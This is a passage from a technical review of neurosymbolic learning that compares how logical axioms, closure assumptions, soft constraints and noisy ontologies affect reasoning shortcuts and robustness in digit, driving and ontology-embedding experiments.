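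An experiment by Mashkova and colleagues shows how extra facts remove shortcuts. A network sees two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only that the second follows the first, with 0 following 4. Five readings fit, because the network can shift every digit by the same amount, for example by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on, with 4 read as 0. Adding the fact that the first digit is even limits it to 0, 2 or 4, which leaves three readings, and adding that it is also prime leaves only 2. With semantic loss and only the "follows" facts, accuracy on the digits was 18%, slightly below chance. When the data also included a random half of the facts about which digits are even or prime, accuracy was 99%, although no image was labeled with its digit.

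In another of their tasks, the ontology includes the rule that spouses have opposite genders, but the pictures contain no information about gender. With one married couple and one other person, four readings are equally good. The researchers measured how far each method was from an even spread across these readings, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Ordinary semantic loss scored 0.99, and an ensemble of four networks scored 0.44. A method that first lists the four readings from the circuit and then learns how to weight them scored 0.02, but it works only when there are few enough readings to list.

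### Whether closure removes shortcuts

The car example has four kinds of scene: an empty road, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and a pedestrian with a red light. Under the one-way rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, the car must stop", the label "go" means that neither is present. The label "stop" allows any combination, including neither, because the car may have stopped for some other reason. A network can therefore interpret each of the three "stop" scenes in four ways, which gives 4³ = 64 sets of interpretations, of which one is correct.

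Clark's completion changes the rule to "the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Each "stop" scene must then contain at least one of the two, which leaves 3³ = 27 sets of interpretations. The completion rules out a network that never detects anything, which would satisfy the one-way rule. But 26 of the 27 sets are still wrong, including one that confuses pedestrians with red lights.

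Open rules leave more room for shortcuts, at least in principle, because adding an axiom can only remove labellings. A true closing axiom therefore never creates a shortcut, but a false one can push the network towards wrong labels. For example, if the car in one training video stopped for a fallen tree, the completed rule pushes the network to detect a pedestrian or a red light that is not there.

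However, closure does not eliminate shortcuts. In Song and Hoehndorf's definition, the program φ computes the answer from the listed concepts alone, so the rules are already complete in Clark's sense, yet shortcuts still appear.

An axiom helps only if it distinguishes between the readings that are still possible. Song and Hoehndorf tested this with pairs of digits labelled only with their sum. A network can get every sum right and still swap the two digits. The table gives the F1 score for individual digits as more axioms are added.

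| Axioms | F1 for the sums | F1 for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.222 |
| Basic structure of the task | 0.986 | 0.211 |
| The same, with odd and even digits | 0.986 | 0.260 |
| The same, with the order of the two digits | 0.988 | 0.498 |

Only the last axiom made a large difference, because the data were built with a fixed order that cannot be inferred from the sums. Also using the axioms to choose the final labelling raised the F1 for the digits to 0.915.

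Song and Hoehndorf use soft axioms, which multiply the probability of a forbidden labelling by a factor between 0 and 1, where a hard axiom would set it to 0. This allows a compromise between an open and a closed reading. For Dischord Records, softening the axiom that everything is an artist or a label with a factor of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, reduces "neither" from 0.08 to 0.029 before normalization. The probability of "artist only" is then 0.68, between the open value of 0.615 and the closed value of 0.727. Song and Hoehndorf prove that an error in a soft axiom has a limited effect on the probabilities, while one wrong hard axiom can exclude the true labelling.

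One of their experiments comes close to testing a false closure. The network reads three binary digits and learns only from the result of a logical formula. The benchmark lists three combinations, 000, 001 and 010, as if no others occurred, but the training data contain others. With the list as a hard constraint, the F1 for the digits was 0.520. Two comparable methods without the list scored 0.775 and 0.776, and using it as a soft constraint gave 0.780. All of them got the formula's result right more than 99.8% of the time, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the damage. The comparison is rough, since the methods differ in other details and the scores without the hard list varied by about 0.2 between runs. The experiment also cannot show how much a true list would help, because it tests only a false one.

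The differences were smaller on real driving scenes, where the axioms were traffic rules. The concept F1 was 0.332 without the rules, 0.336 with hard rules and 0.362 with soft ones. Soft axioms have their own weakness. Deliberately adding an axiom that favoured a shortcut moved the predictions towards that shortcut, and more so as the axiom's weight increased.

None of these experiments changes only the closure assumption. The pizza experiment also removed half of a definition, and the three-digit experiment also changed the method. To isolate the assumption's effect, researchers would have to give the same network scores and rules to two systems that differ only in whether they allow unlisted facts to be true.

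### False facts and damaged images

Ontologies do not always make a system more robust to noise. Loesch, Singh and colleagues, in *NSORN*, added false facts to ontologies about pizzas, families and universities. They used three kinds of noise:

- **Logical:** facts that break an axiom, such as listing one person as both a man and a woman.
- **Statistical:** links that a trained network considers very unlikely.
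- **Random:** existing facts with one end replaced by a random name.

The study compared three methods. OWL2Vec* and Box2EL both turn an ontology into lists of numbers. OWL2Vec* takes random walks through the ontology and treats them as sentences to learn from, while Box2EL represents each class as a box in space. R-GCN is a graph neural network that learns from the links between things and does no logical reasoning. A conventional reasoner worked out which facts the clean ontology entails, and the test was how highly each method ranked those facts.

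On the family ontology, OWL2Vec* was the best of the three methods at assigning people to classes when the data were clean, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.562. In the worst noisy condition, with as many false facts as true ones, its score fell to 0.166. Box2EL's score fell from 0.299 to 0.110, but R-GCN's only fell from 0.323 to 0.295. With the larger set of pizzas, logical noise reduced the score of OWL2Vec* from 0.254 to 0.040, while R-GCN's stayed about the same. On the university ontology, however, OWL2Vec* was the best method for predicting relations when the data were clean, and logical noise hardly affected its score.

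These results count against a general claim that ontologies protect a system from noise, but they provide little evidence about circuits, because both ontology methods only approximate the axioms and neither computes which labellings are consistent. The test also suited R-GCN, because the researchers added noise only to the test data, so the network had learned from clean facts, and because they used an R-GCN to generate the statistical noise. All the methods kept the same treatment of missing facts throughout. In their replies to reviewers, Loesch and colleagues accepted that the benchmark was limited in scope and confined their conclusions to their own set-up.

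In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) damaged the images instead of the facts. They tested Scallop, a language that feeds a network's scores into a logic program. To save time, Scallop counts only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer. For example, two digits between 0 and 2 can add up to 2 in three ways, and with k = 1 the program considers only the most likely one.

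The study compared Scallop with systems that use the same kind of image network but replace the logic program with further network layers. The tasks included adding as many as five handwritten digits, recognising objects from 11 concepts such as "has wheels", and identifying leaves by their shape, edge and texture. The study tested the systems on images damaged in ways that included fog, rotation, blur and compression, and on images altered by deliberate attacks. It also measured how well the systems' confidence matched their accuracy.

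Across these tests, Scallop had an advantage mainly when the task involved known operations such as arithmetic and the input was large, as with sums of several images. On other tasks the logic program did not reliably help, and changing k made little difference. Some of the Scallop systems learned shortcuts. They were as accurate as the purely neural systems on ordinary images but more vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

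Richards and colleagues measure damage as the share of its original accuracy that a system loses. By this measure, a system that falls from 90% to 72% (a 20% loss) is less robust than one that falls from 50% to 45% (a 10% loss), even though the second is wrong far more often. The purely neural systems have no logic program, so the comparison with them measures the effect of the whole program and cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of treating underivable facts as false.
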